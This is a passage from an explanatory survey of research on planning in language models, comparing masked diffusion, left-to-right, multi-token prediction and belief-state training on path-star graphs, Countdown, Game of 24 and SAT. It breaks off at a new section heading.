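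The model depends heavily on taking these steps one at a time. On graphs with two arms of 20 nodes, it got 99.96% of path nodes right when it filled one position per pass, 99.57% with two, 75.6% with four, and 35.6% with eight. In the eight-token runs, only about 4% of the nodes in the middle of the path were right. The model had also begun to fill some positions forward from the start, which suggests it had learned a little about longer connections, but not enough to rely on.

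Diffusion models used in practice have a related problem when they write long answers in blocks, finishing one before starting the next. When Trainin and colleagues split a ten-node path into two blocks of five, the model filled the first block from left to right because the end of the path was not yet available. It went back to working mostly from the goal only in the second block.

### Training does not always find the backward route

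*On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* trained models on 800,000 graphs, each with five arms of five nodes. It ran each method with eight random seeds, which set the random choices in training, such as the network's initial weights. It tested the two basic methods and three others that divide the answer into blocks.

| Method | Order of filling | Result |
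|---|---|---|
| Left to right | One token after another | About 20%, which is chance |
| Standard masked diffusion | Any order | Near 100%, but some runs stall |
| Block diffusion | Blocks from left to right, any order within a block | Near 100% |
| Scatter | All blocks in parallel, left to right within each | Near 100% |
| Jigsaw | Surest block first, left to right within it | No better than guessing |

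Jigsaw's failure shows how much generation order matters. It correctly picks a block near the goal but then has to write that block's leftmost node before the nodes that would identify it. It failed completely with blocks of four tokens, sometimes succeeded with blocks of two, and was nearly perfect with single-token blocks, which let it fill positions in any order.

Letting a model fill positions in any order isn't sufficient either. Some standard diffusion runs solved the task, while others that differed only in the seed did not. Scatter had failed runs too. In one, the model filled the position next to the start first, as a left-to-right model would, and the rest of its answer did not form a path. The researchers tried to encourage the backward order by hiding the early nodes more often during training. This made learning faster at first, but ordinary random hiding caught up by 200,000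 steps and ended with higher accuracy.

Frydenlund's 2024 experiments also included masked models that could fill in the path in any order, but none learned to fill it in backward. Those that succeeded at the task did just as well when they wrote the whole path in a single pass, so they must have computed it internally. Frydenlund's models were trained on far fewer graphs than the diffusion models of Trainin and colleagues, but their architecture and training also differed in other ways, and it is unclear which difference mattered.

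### Does diffusion look further ahead?

To find out where diffusion's advantage comes from, Trainin and colleagues changed what the models had to write. The table uses the running example.

| Variant | What the model writes | Which model needs fewer training graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5, 3, 9, 7 | Diffusion, by a margin that grows with the graph |
| Reversed | 7, 9, 3, 5 | Neither |
| First branch only | 3, with no later nodes to fill in | Neither |
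| Hinted | 9, 7, after receiving 5, 3 | Neither |

The first-branch variant is the decisive test of whether diffusion looks ahead better than left-to-right generation. It has no later positions to fill, so a diffusion model can't write the path backward from the goal and has to trace the whole arm internally. Diffusion lost its lead on this variant, needing about as many graphs as the left-to-right model, which suggests that it isn't better at looking ahead.

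The other two variants show that the models also learn single lookups equally well. In the reversed task, both can work back from the goal, and their learning curves were nearly identical. In the hinted task, the models trained as usual but received the correct first branch at test time. The left-to-right model reached high accuracy on the hinted task when it made its first jump on the original task. By about that point, the diffusion model had completely mastered the original task because it needed only single lookups, while the left-to-right model still had to learn to choose the branch.

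The models' internal representations fit this explanation. Nodes at different distances from the start remained clearly separated through the deeper layers of the left-to-right model, but this separation faded in the diffusion model, as expected if that model needs only information about which node comes next.

Diffusion models can also learn orders other than backwards. Trainin and colleagues built a graph with a junction near each end, so that neither direction was easy, and gave the model one node in the middle of the path. The diffusion model learned to begin at that node and work outwards in both directions. Every step in this order was again a single lookup, but such an order existed only because the question supplied the middle node. Diffusion's advantage on these graphs was that it could find an easier order. Trainin and colleagues leave open whether it is any better at planning when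 no easy order exists, and the first-branch test gives no sign that it is.

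## Subgoal imbalance: a graph with a distracting path, and the Countdown numbers game

Trainin and colleagues traced diffusion's advantage on path-star graphs to the order in which the model fills in the answer. An earlier explanation, proposed by Ye and colleagues in 2024, puts more weight on training. They argue that left-to-right training makes a few subgoals much harder to learn than the others, because the model can see so little when it predicts them. They call this subgoal imbalance, and argue that diffusion training makes the same subgoals easier. They tested the idea on a small graph puzzle and then on harder problems, including a numbers game called Countdown.

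### Two routes that cross

A path-star graph has its only junction at the start, which is why writing the route backward makes the task easy. Ye and colleagues wanted a graph that reversal would not solve, so they used two routes that cross at a shared node. Suppose the routes are 8-0-2-11-5-3 and 6-10-2-4-1-9, and the model has to get from 8 to 3. It reads the ten edges in shuffled order, followed by the start and the goal, and writes the path as a list of edges:

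- Answer: 8,0 / 0,2 / 2,11 / 11,5 / 5,3

The only choice comes at node 2, where the next node could be 11 or 4. The goal is three steps past node 2, so this puzzle has a planning distance of 3. A model that wrote the path backward would also have to choose at node 2, between 0 and 10, with the start two steps further on.

The planning distance ranges from 0 to 5, depending on where the routes cross. At distance 0 they cross at the goal, so the model has no choice to make. At distance 1 the next node is the goal, which the model can copy from the question, but at longer distances it has to look ahead.

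Ye and colleagues trained small transformers (3 layers, about 6 million parameters) on 50,000 graphs with mixed planning distances. The table gives the percentage of new graphs that each model solved. In the third column, training gave extra weight to the tokens the model predicted badly, a technique explained below.

| Planning distance | Left to right | Left to right, extra weight on hard tokens | Diffusion |
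|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 51.1 | 52.1 | 100 |
| 3 | 46.9 | 51.5 | 100 |
| 4 | 52.0 | 50.3 | 100 |
| 5 | 49.9 | 51.9 | 100 |

With two branches to choose from, guessing would score about 50%. A left-to-right model that wrote the path backward had the reverse problem. It solved distances 4 and 5, where the crossing is at or next to the start, but did little better than guessing on the rest. A model given teacherless training, which had worked on small path-star graphs, did not even fit the training examples here and wrote paths that were not in the graph.

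Making the left-to-right model bigger did not help at first. Versions with 85 million, 303 million and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on the same 50,000 graphs, still failed at some distances. A fine-tuned LLaMA 7B succeeded at every distance. LLaMA had already trained on a lot of ordinary text, so its success could come from its size, its earlier training or both. Either way, a left-to-right model learned the task through next-token prediction.

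More data helped too. Ye and colleagues measured how many examples each method needed to reach 90% accuracy at a given distance. Left-to-right models needed only 10,000 for the two easy distances, but exponentially more as the distance grew. Diffusion needed far less data overall, and slightly less for crossings in the middle of the path than for those near either end. Ye and colleagues suggest that this is because a middle position has more nearby tokens to help with the prediction.

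A more concrete explanation is based on the shape of the graph. Tracing edges from the start or the goal leads to every node on the path without passing a junction. This takes at most two steps when the crossing is at distance 2 or 3, three at distances 1 and 4, and four at distances 0 and 5. This explanation depends on the graph and not on how the model generates its answer, which fits the U-shaped curve that teacherless training also produced.

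### One hard token, many contexts

Ye and colleagues state subgoal imbalance as "Proposition 1", but it is an unproved hypothesis. They propose that the difficulty of learning a token can vary greatly with how a model breaks up the text, and that some tokens may need much more data or be infeasible to learn. They don't define difficulty or say when the imbalance will arise, so the case for it rests on the experiments.

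The paper's more specific claim is that diffusion copes better because it predicts the hard token from varying contexts, some of which make it easy. In the example, the hard token is the 11 that follows "2,". A left-to-right model always predicts it from all the tokens before it and none of those after it, whereas a diffusion model predicts it with a different selection of tokens hidden each time.

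| What the model sees | How it can find the missing 11 |
|---|---|
| 8,0 / 0,2 / 2,? / 11,5 / 5,3 | Copy the next node |
| 8,0 / 0,2 / 2,? / ?,5 / 5,3 | Find the one edge that leads into 5 |
| 8,0 / 0,2 / 2,? / ?,? / ?,? | Take the goal from the question and trace back two edges |

The left-to-right model gets only the context in the last row. Ye and colleagues call each partly hidden answer a "view", borrowing from multi-view learning, a branch of machine learning that combines several partial descriptions of the same thing. They propose that what a model learns from the easy views carries over to the hard ones. For instance, a model that can find the edge into 5 already has half of the procedure it needs for the last row.

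The two losses show the difference. For token n, the next-token loss has a single term, while the diffusion loss adds up many:

Σₜ w(t) × E[u], where u = −log p(xₙ | the answer as hidden at step t)

The step t runs from 1, when almost everything is visible, to T, when everything is hidden. E is the average over random choices of what to hide, w(t) is the weight of step t, and u counts only when token n is hidden.

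To check the explanation, Ye and colleagues measured the trained diffusion model's loss on one hard token at planning distance 3 in 1,000 partly hidden answers. The loss was low when little of the answer was hidden and rose as more was hidden. They then gave the diffusion model only the tokens to the left, the same context a left-to-right model gets, and its loss was still well below the left-to-right model's. Diffusion training had therefore taught a prediction that next-token training had not, even though the left-only context was just one of many in diffusion training.

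This is good evidence that the advantage doesn't come only from generation order, but weaker evidence that it comes from the easy views, because a diffusion model also has no causal mask, which made a difference in Frydenlund's path-star experiments. The weighted left-to-right model in the earlier table rules out one simpler explanation, that the hard token counts for too little in the loss. Giving that token more weight changed nothing, presumably because the model still never saw it in an easier context.

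Variety in the training contexts is not useful in itself. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* argues that on path-star graphs, randomly hiding tokens covers every possible order, but only the backward orders provide a robust learning signal. The other contexts take up training time. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and calculate how rarely any particular context appears in a diffusion model's training. When the model predicts one token of a 25-token answer with half of the other 24 hidden, there are about 2.7 million ways to choose the hidden tokens.

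The crossing graph also does not rule out the explanation that Trainin and colleagues later gave. It prevents a model from solving the problem by always writing backward, but a model that can write in any order can start at both ends. From 8 it can find 0 and then 2, and from 3 it can find 5 and then 11. Each step takes one lookup and involves no choice of branch. Trainin and colleagues saw their diffusion model do something similar in the opposite direction, working outward from a middle node. Ye and colleagues did not report the order in which their model filled in these paths, so its perfect score could come from better training, an easier order or both.

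### Giving hard tokens more weight

If some tokens are much harder than others, it makes sense for training to concentrate on them. The weight w(t) can't do this because it applies to every hidden token at step t alike. Ye and colleagues therefore add a second weight for each token:

v = a × (1 − exp(−u))^b

Since u is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token, exp(−u) is simply p. The weight is therefore a × (1 − p)^b, which is close to zero for a token the model already predicts confidently and close to a for one it gets badly wrong. The full loss multiplies the two weights:

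L = Σₙ Σₜ w(t) × v × u

Multi-granularity diffusion modeling gets its name from setting weights at two levels, for both the whole partly hidden answer and each token in it. The table uses a = 0.25 and b = 2, the values that worked best on Countdown.

| Probability of the correct token | Loss u | Weight v | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (easy) | 0.105 | 0.0025 | 0.00026 |
| 0.5 (a coin toss) | 0.693 | 0.0625 | 0.043 |
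| 0.1 (hard) | 2.303 | 0.2025 | 0.466 |

The extra weight raises the hard token's contribution to the loss from about 22 times the easy token's to about 1,770 times. A token's weight falls automatically as the model learns to predict it.

### Countdown

The crossing graph has only one hard choice. Countdown, named after a television game show, has several. The player gets a few numbers and has to combine them by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target, using each number once. With 97, 38, 3 and 17 and a target of 14, one solution is:

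- 97 − 38 = 59
- 59 − 17 = 42
- 42 ÷ 3 = 14

Subtracting 38 from 97 is a good first move only because of what the player can do with 59 afterwards. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) had already used the game to test language models in *Stream of Search (SoS)*. They count four operations for every pair of numbers, so a game with four numbers has 24 possible first moves, 12 second moves and 4 third moves, which makes 1,152 sequences. Three numbers allow only 48 sequences, while five allow 46,080.

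Ye and colleagues used the same set-up, with 500,000 training problems and targets between 10 and 100. They held back a tenth of the targets for testing. The left-to-right models wrote only the equations, with no reasoning beforehand. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | Parameters | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right, trained from scratch | 6 million | 94.1 | 31.9 | 4.3 |
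| Left to right, trained from scratch | 85 million | 95.9 | 45.8 | 5.1 |
| Left to right, trained from scratch | 303 million | 96.4 | 41.3 | 4.5 |
| LLaMA, fine-tuned | 13 billion | 96.5 | 51.1 | 7.4 |
| Multi-granularity diffusion | 6 million | 98.1 | 52.0 | 27.0 |
| Multi-granularity diffusion | 85 million | 99.5 | 91.5 | 46.6 |
| Multi-granularity diffusion | 303 million | 99.9 | 88.3 | 39.0 |

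Every model does well with three numbers. A gap between the models appears as the number of possible sequences grows, and pretraining doesn't close it this time, since even LLaMA 13B solves only half of the four-number problems. Ye and colleagues stress that their smallest diffusion model beats LLaMA 13B. The difference is large on five numbers, but on four it is less than one percentage point in a test of 1,000 problems, which is too small to mean much.

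On problems with four and five numbers, the biggest model of each kind did worse than the middle one, probably because it had too little training data for its size. When Ye and colleagues doubled the training set to a million problems, the 303-million-parameter left-to-right model's score on four numbers rose to 53.3%, and the diffusion model's rose to 95.6%.

### Where the 46 points come from

Ye and colleagues also varied the training weights and the generation method of the 85-million-parameter diffusion model, which helps to separate their contributions to its lead on four-number problems.

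| Model | Order of filling | Solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | One token after another | 45.8 |
| Diffusion, multi-granularity loss | Everything in one step | 75 |
| Diffusion, no weights | Random | 82.1 |
| Diffusion, no weights | Surest first | 87.3 |
| Diffusion, best weights | Surest first | 91.5 |

The new loss contributes little of the difference. Diffusion without any weighting already solves 87.3%, and an existing diffusion method called RDM came within a point of the new one on five-number problems. Even the four-point gain from weighting is uncertain, because it is for the best of several settings and accuracy also changed when the balance between easy and hard tokens didn't. Raising the constant a, which multiplies every token's loss equally, from 0.25 to 1 lowered accuracy by 1.1 points in one comparison and raised it by 2.4 in another.

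When the diffusion model writes the whole answer in one step, it can't choose an order or build on its earlier choices. It still beat the left-to-right model by 29 points and ran about ten times as fast. On five-number problems it solved 12.7%, against 5.1%. This favors the training explanation, because the model must have learned to work out much of the solution internally. The result for VDM, another diffusion model in the comparison, also supports that explanation. VDM works on continuous values, so it has no tokens to reveal in a chosen order, yet it solved 73.4% of four-number problems.

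A later experiment suggests that decoding order matters much more. *Hierarchical Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeats the Countdown test with masked diffusion models of 6 million parameters. When the models filled positions in random order, they solved 6.7% of four-number problems and 0.3% of five-number problems, far fewer than Ye and colleagues' left-to-right model of the same size. With confidence-based decoding, the scores rose to 47.4% and 21.4%. The paper therefore attributes diffusion's lead on Countdown to any-order decoding.

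These results are hard to reconcile fully. With a random order, Ye and colleagues' model scored about 5 points lower and the smaller models about 40 points lower. A larger network can do more computation in a single pass, so it should depend less on finding an easy order, but the two experiments also differed in their training and sampling. Most plausibly, both explanations are partly right, and order matters more for small models.

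### False equations that reach the target

Ye and colleagues then looked at how the models fail. They checked the arithmetic in each equation of the left-to-right model's four-number solutions, whether or not the equation was a useful step. It got 0.2% of first equations and 7.2% of second equations wrong, but 48.9% of third equations. With 16, 4, 40 and 51 and a target of 87, for example, it wrote:

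- 51 − 40 = 11
- 16 × 4 = 64
- 11 + 64 = 87

The last sum is really 75. A correct solution is 16 ÷ 4 = 4, 40 + 51 = 91 and 91 − 4 = 87. The model's first two equations are correct, so it can do arithmetic, and the trouble began with its choice of numbers. Ye and colleagues found that the left-to-right model made many more planning errors in the first equation than the diffusion model did. By the third equation, only two numbers are left and the model can't change its earlier choices. If those two numbers can't produce the goal, it writes a false equation that ends in the right number, which Ye and colleagues call "the regretful compromise".

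The model solved 45.8% of problems and failed on the other 54.2%. A false third equation always means failure, so about nine in ten failures ended with one, if the accuracy and the rate of false third equations come from the same test. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, found the same pattern in their own left-to-right models, where most calculation errors were in the last equation.

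The model may simply be copying the target from the question, rather than noticing its mistake as the name suggests. Every training solution ends with the target, and teacher forcing always supplies two correct equations before the last one, so copying predicts the final number perfectly without any arithmetic. When the model's own earlier equations leave numbers that can't make the target, copying produces a false equation. This would be similar to the Clever Hans cheat, since it works only when the correct earlier steps are supplied.

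But copying can't explain every failure. Ye and colleagues show eight problems that their left-to-right model got wrong. In three, the last equation was false but gave the target. In three others, it was true but missed the target, such as 80 + 1 = 81 when the target was 89. In the other two, it was false and missed the target.

The diffusion model solved five of these eight problems. In the other three, it also reached the target through false arithmetic, ending one attempt with 21 − 12 = 39. Eight chosen examples can't establish how common this is, but they show that false equations aren't limited to left-to-right generation. The diffusion model writes fewer of them mainly because it finds a correct solution more often.

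### Writing out the search

A person playing Countdown usually starts writing before they see the whole solution. They try a combination, and if it fails, they try another. A left-to-right model can do this too if it has room to write down its attempts. Stream of Search was designed for this, and it was the only baseline in Ye and colleagues' comparison that learned to search in writing.

*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* gives a small example with the numbers 2, 3 and 5 and a target of 10. As *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) lays it out, the search goes as follows:

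1. Try 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves 3 and 10. These make 13 or 7, so go back.
2. Try 2 × 3 = 6, which leaves 5 and 6. These make 11 or 1, so go back.
3. Try 2 + 3 = 5, which leaves 5 and 5. These make 10, which is the target.

The training text contains all of this, including the dead ends. Gandhi and colleagues generated 500,000 such traces with 12 simple search programs, which chose what to try using rules of thumb, such as how close the sum of the remaining numbers was to the target. They trained one 250-million-parameter model on the traces and another on clean solutions to the same problems. On new four-number problems, the model trained on traces solved 51.3% and the other solved 25.7%. Only 57% of the traces reached the target, so the better model was trained on fewer correct solutions.

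Ye and colleagues list Stream of Search at 54.2% and conclude that training on search traces has limited benefits. Much of that limit comes from the traces, because the 12 search programs that produced them were unreliable. The model did slightly worse than the programs' average, and it made only about ten passes through its data. When Gandhi and colleagues trained it further, either on its own successful attempts or with a reward for correct and short ones, its accuracy rose by 5 or 6 points. The improved models solved about 4% of a set of problems that none of the programs could solve. The 54.2% therefore doesn't show how well a left-to-right model can do with written search.

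Length is a more serious drawback. A four-number solution takes about 25 tokens, while a search trace for a five-number problem can run to 60,000. Gandhi and colleagues kept to four numbers because their model could handle only 4,096 tokens at a time. Diffusion avoids this problem because its trial and error, if that is what it does, takes place inside the network and adds no text to the output.

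### Game of 24 and logical formulas

The Game of 24 is Countdown with four numbers and a fixed target of 24. Ye and colleagues compared their 85-million-parameter models, trained on four-number Countdown, with published results for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. The last column shows the total number of tokens read and written, relative to the small models.

| Model and method | Solved (%) | Tokens |
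|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, answering directly | 7.3 | 28× |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 4.0 | 61× |
| GPT-4, best of many chains by vote | 9.0 | 241× |
| GPT-4, Tree of Thoughts | 74.0 | 186× |
| Left to right, 85 million parameters | 18.8 | 1× |
| Diffusion, 85 million parameters | 76.0 | 1× |

Tree of Thoughts is an outside search program that prompts the language model to propose steps and rate how promising they are, then backtracks from the bad ones. With its help, GPT-4, a left-to-right model, did about as well as diffusion. The other GPT-4 rows are a poor guide to the limits of left-to-right generation, because GPT-4 was given five examples in its prompt, whereas the small models had trained on half a million similar problems. The comparison also predates models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The informative comparison is between the two small models,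 which scored 18.8% (left-to-right) and 76.0% (diffusion).

Ye and colleagues also tested Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. The problem is to give each variable in a logical formula the value true or false so that the whole formula comes out true. A formula might require that:

- x₁ is true or x₂ is false;
- x₁ is false, or x₂ is true, or x₃ is true;
- x₁ is false.

Making x₁ and x₂ false and x₃ true satisfies all three conditions. SAT is a standard example of a globally constrained problem. It is also NP-complete, so a fast general method for solving it would also solve many scheduling and planning problems quickly.

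The test formulas had five, seven or nine variables, with three variables in each condition. Ye and colleagues set the number of conditions close to the point where random formulas are hardest for conventional solvers, about 41 conditions for five variables and 52 for nine. With five variables, the diffusion model did well and the left-to-right model was slightly less accurate. Both became less accurate as the formulas grew, and the gap between them widened.

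This is the same trend as in Countdown, and on Sudoku the gap was even wider, at 100% against 20.7%. But the SAT problems are very small. Nine variables allow only 512 combinations of values, which a conventional program could check almost instantly. Three sizes are also too few to tell how the gap would change on formulas of practical interest.

### How even was the contest?

Ye and colleagues gave the left-to-right and diffusion models the same data, sizes, batch sizes and learning rates, but trained the diffusion models for much longer. The diffusion models made 600 passes through the Countdown data, compared with 40 for the left-to-right models, and 1,200 passes through the crossing-graph data, compared with 200. Ye and colleagues explain that they trained the left-to-right models until they converged, and the accuracy of those models had leveled off. But Trainin and colleagues found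 that left-to-right models trained on path-star graphs can stay at chance for a long time before improving again, so a plateau doesn't prove that a model has finished learning.

Longer training alone seems unlikely to close the gap on Countdown. Teoh and colleagues trained a 12-layer left-to-right model on the same number of four-number problems for 204 passes. They also inserted eight "pause tokens" before the answer, which carry no information but give the network extra computation. The model solved 33.1% of problems, less than the 45.8% that Ye and colleagues' left-to-right model reached in 40 passes. Gandhi and colleagues' clean-solution model reached 25.7%. Details of format and testing differed, but the left-to-right model that Ye and colleagues used for comparison clearly wasn't unusually weak.

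The more important restriction is the lack of free written reasoning. A Countdown solution contains intermediate steps, but each equation is part of the final answer, and the model can't take back a bad one. Apart from Stream of Search, every left-to-right model trained for the comparison had to commit to its first equation immediately. The results therefore show that small left-to-right models trained on finished solutions are bad at finding such solutions without a draft, not that left-to-right models in general can't solve these problems.

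These results also don't show that the order of writing is the obstacle, because part of the weakness that Ye and colleagues found comes from the training objective and can be reduced without giving up left-to-right generation. Teoh and colleagues kept their left-to-right network and its way of generating text, but changed the training loss so that the network also had to predict what comes after the next token. Accuracy on Countdown rose from 33.1% to between 57% and 59% with the best versions. *LightMTP* (2026) also reports that training to predict several tokens ahead substantially beats next-token training on Countdown targets the model has not seen before.

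## Training left-to-right models to predict further ahead

A model can write strictly from left to right and still train on more than the next token. Multi-token prediction does this with several output heads, small layers that each turn the network's internal state into probabilities for one token. The first head predicts the next token, the second head the token after that, and so on, all from the same prefix. This parallel design comes from *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024). With k heads, the loss averages over them:

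L = −(1/k) Σₙ Σₘ log pₘ(xₙ₊ₘ | x₁, …, xₙ)

Here m runs from 1 to k, and pₘ is the probability from head m. With k = 1, this is the ordinary next-token loss. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, dropped the extra heads after training and generated text with the first head alone. Any gain must therefore come from how training the extra heads changed the shared network. This isolates the effect of the training objective, unlike a comparison with diffusion.

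In a path-star graph with arms 5-8-2-6 and 5-3-9-7, the answer for goal 7 is 5, 3, 9, 7. After reading 5, the first head has to predict 3 and the second has to predict 9. The second head doesn't receive the 3, so it can't look up the edge from 3 to 9, but it can look up the edge that leads into 7. After 5, 3, the second head has to predict 7, which it can copy from the question. The extra head therefore trains the network on predictions that need no lookups or one, as steps toward the two lookups needed to predict 3 at the start. Unlike teacherless training, this method still supplies the correct earlier nodes, so the first head can still learn the Clever Hans cheat.

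Huang and colleagues trained transformers with 16 million parameters on graphs with two arms of five nodes. With 500,000 examples, a model with a second head to predict one extra token solved 100% of new graphs. Models trained only to predict the next token stayed at 50%, regardless of the amount of data. They also trained an eight-layer transformer on a million graphs with five arms of five nodes. Next-token training reached 97% on the training graphs but only 20% on new ones, which is chance. Training with three heads reached 100% on both.

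### When the cheat is not available

The extra heads might help only by weakening the cheat. To test this, Huang and colleagues built a binary-tree task, in which the route branches at every step instead of only at the start. Knowing the previous node leaves two candidates for the next one, and the model has to look towards the goal to choose between them.

Models trained on next-token prediction learned this task, and they improved with more data and larger networks. Multi-token training still worked better in most settings, especially when data or parameters were scarce. Huang and colleagues conclude that its benefit is not limited to avoiding the cheat. They give less weight to results from the largest settings, where a next-token model may have memorised all the possible problems.

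The trees also support Frydenlund's explanation that models fail on the path-star task because training lacks easier versions of the problem. The last choice in a tree needs almost no lookahead because one of the two candidates is the goal. The choice before it needs one lookup back from the goal, and earlier choices need more. Ordinary next-token training on trees therefore includes practice at every distance from the goal.

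Huang and colleagues then tried Countdown and 3-SAT, the form of Boolean satisfiability in which each condition has three variables. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved.

| Tokens predicted at each position | Countdown | 3-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (next-token training) | 60.27 | 10.40 |
| 2 | 60.36 | 28.17 |
| 3 | 63.20 | 69.50 |
| 4 | 62.09 | 63.10 |
| 5 | 62.75 | 82.83 |
| 6 | 63.17 | 82.00 |
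| 7 | 64.93 | 87.47 |

The two columns probably differ because the answers differ in length. The formulas had seven variables, so seven heads can cover a whole answer if each value takes one token. A Countdown solution is about 25 tokens long, so seven heads cover less than a third of it. Even with multi-token training, Countdown accuracy remains far below the roughly 90% that diffusion models reached on their version of the game.

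The 3-SAT gain is large, but it comes from a single setting, a model with 5.3 million parameters trained on 50,000 formulas. On trees, next-token training partly caught up with more data, and it might do so here too. The Countdown scores are the best each model reached at any point in training, which makes all the models look better.

### How a second head can teach the first layer

To find out why the extra head helps, Huang and colleagues analysed a transformer with only two layers on graphs with two arms of three nodes. Suppose the arms are 5-3-7 and 5-8-6 and the goal is 7. The network reads four edges, then the goal and the start:

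| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 3 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

At position 10 it has to predict 3, the node between the start and the goal. It can do this in two steps:

1. In the first layer, every position fetches the token just before it. Position 10 fetches the goal, 7. Position 2, where 7 appears in an edge, fetches 3.
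2. In the second layer, position 10 looks through the edges for the 7 it has just fetched. It finds position 2 and takes the 3 held there.

Huang and colleagues call this reverse reasoning, because the network starts from the goal and works back. They prove that suitable weights exist, so a next-token model could in principle use the same method. The method is hard to learn because neither step is useful without the other.

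The second head solves this problem by giving the first layer a task of its own. At position 10, the second head has to predict the goal, which is always at position 9. In the simplified network this head reads the first layer's output directly, so its gradient, the signal that determines how each weight changes, reaches the first layer without passing through the second. Huang and colleagues call this gradient decoupling. They prove that this signal alone trains the first layer to read from one position back. With that layer fixed, the ordinary next-token loss trains the second layer to find the matching edge.

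Under next-token training, the first layer gets its training signal only through the second layer, which initially averages over all ten positions. The correct answer, 3, appears somewhere in the edge list and never at position 9, so the signal pushes the first layer's attention away from position 9 and towards the edge list. This is the opposite of what the two-step method requires.

The proof relies on many simplifications:

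- The network has one attention head per layer and no other processing, and it handles token identity and position separately.
- Huang and colleagues fix several weights in advance and train the two layers one after the other.
- The goal always comes just before the start, so the first layer can find it by distance alone.
- The result for next-token training covers only the direction of the first updates. It doesn't prove that longer training must fail.

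The model in the proof is also unusual in giving the second head direct access to the first layer. In the standard design, all the heads sit on top of the whole network, so signals reach the early layers less directly. The two-step method also doesn't complete the route. Once the model has written 3, the same two steps produce 3 again instead of 7, and the training signal that should correct this is vanishingly small. The proof explains how a model can learn the hard first choice, but not how it learns to write the full answer.

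There is some evidence that the idea also applies to the eight-layer transformer. When choosing the first node, the model trained with three heads attended mainly to the goal, in layers 3 and 4, while the next-token model attended mainly to the start, in layers 7 and 8. This fits reverse reasoning, although any model that reliably picks the right arm has to use the goal somehow.

### Looking beyond the next few tokens

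Predicting a few extra tokens is not enough on longer routes. Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, trained GPT-Mini on graphs with two arms of six or eight nodes. Predicting one extra token gave perfect accuracy on the training graphs but failed on new ones, and longer arms made the failure worse. Even with four extra heads, the model could not solve the eight-node graphs. The cheat is harder but still possible for a head that predicts two tokens ahead, because it can follow edges forward from the last correct node using two lookups instead of one.

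Adding a head for every future token would soon become impractical, so Mahajan and colleagues use one extra head to predict a summary of the later tokens. The simplest summary lists these tokens in no particular order. In the earlier example, after reading 5, the summary head has to predict that 9 and 7 are on the route. With this target, GPT-Mini solved the task perfectly on both graph sizes.

In ordinary text, such a list would contain many unpredictable words. A second version therefore trains another language model to read from right to left and uses its internal state as the summary, which the left-to-right model learns to predict. Mahajan and colleagues compared the two versions on sequences of several unrelated parts. The plain list sped up learning only with six or fewer parts, whereas the learned summary helped at every length they tried.

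Hu and colleagues also use a right-to-left network in the Belief State Transformer, but they train it together with the left-to-right one. A forward encoder F summarises the beginning of a text, and a backward encoder B summarises the end. From these two summaries, the model predicts the token just after the beginning and the token just before the end. For a beginning that stops at token t and an end that starts at token s, the loss is

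L = −log p(xₜ₊₁ | F, B) − log p(xₛ₋₁ | F, B)

Training covers all combinations of beginnings and ends. Suppose the beginning contains the graph, the question and the first node, 5. If the end is empty, the model must predict 7. If the end is 7, it must predict 9, and if the end is 9, 7, it must predict 3. The backward encoder never receives the graph, so the forward summary must already contain the whole arm. To generate text, the model always uses an empty end and writes from left to right as usual.

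The Belief State Transformer solved graphs with two arms of 5 nodes. It also solved the larger graphs on which teacherless training had failed, those with five arms of 5 nodes and those with two arms of 20. Without either the backward encoder or the prediction of the previous token, the model only guessed an arm.

Hu and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained Belief State Transformer has a forward summary containing everything needed to generate the rest of the text, which they call a belief state. Multi-token prediction gives no such guarantee, because each head predicts its token separately. Suppose one prompt calls for two coin tosses that always match and another for two independent tosses. Both predictions should be 50-50 in either case, so a network can get them right without representing whether the tosses are linked. The Belief State Transformer has to represent this because it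 must predict the first toss given the second. However, the number of prefix-suffix combinations grows with the square of the text's length, and Hu and colleagues tested the model only on small problems and short children's stories.

### Tasks that no reordering makes easy

On path-star graphs, reversing the answer works as well as any of these methods. Nagarajan and colleagues looked for tasks where reordering the answer would not help and where the model has to invent something instead of finding one correct answer. They scored models on the share of their outputs that were valid, different from one another and absent from the training data.

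Their simplest task, sibling discovery, does have an easy order. The model memorises a graph of parents and children during training, and must then name two children followed by the parent they share. This is easier if it chooses the parent first. Nagarajan and colleagues compare the task to writing a pun that links spies and shoes through the word "sneakers", where the writer needs the punchline first. Next-token training teaches the model to work out the parent from the two children, which is trivial, so it has no reason to choose a parent in advance. It has to learn which children go together pair by pair. With 10 parents of 10 children each, there are about 1,000 pairs but only 100 links between parent and child.

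In the other three tasks, no part of the answer comes naturally before the rest, so the model has to coordinate all the parts. For one task, it must produce three nodes of a memorised graph that are all linked to each other. For the remaining two, it must produce a shuffled list of edges that would form a single circle or a single line.

Nagarajan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, on a mixture of the next-token and teacherless losses. The model still wrote from left to right, and its score rose on all four tasks, nearly fivefold on the two that used a memorised graph. An 86-million-parameter transformer gained little or nothing from the same change, although a diffusion model of similar size did up to five times better than next-token training. Nagarajan and colleagues expect the gap to shrink with more data, since models do learn these tasks from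 next-token training, but inefficiently. The teacherless loss seems hard for small networks to learn from, as it was on path-star graphs.

### Latent lookahead

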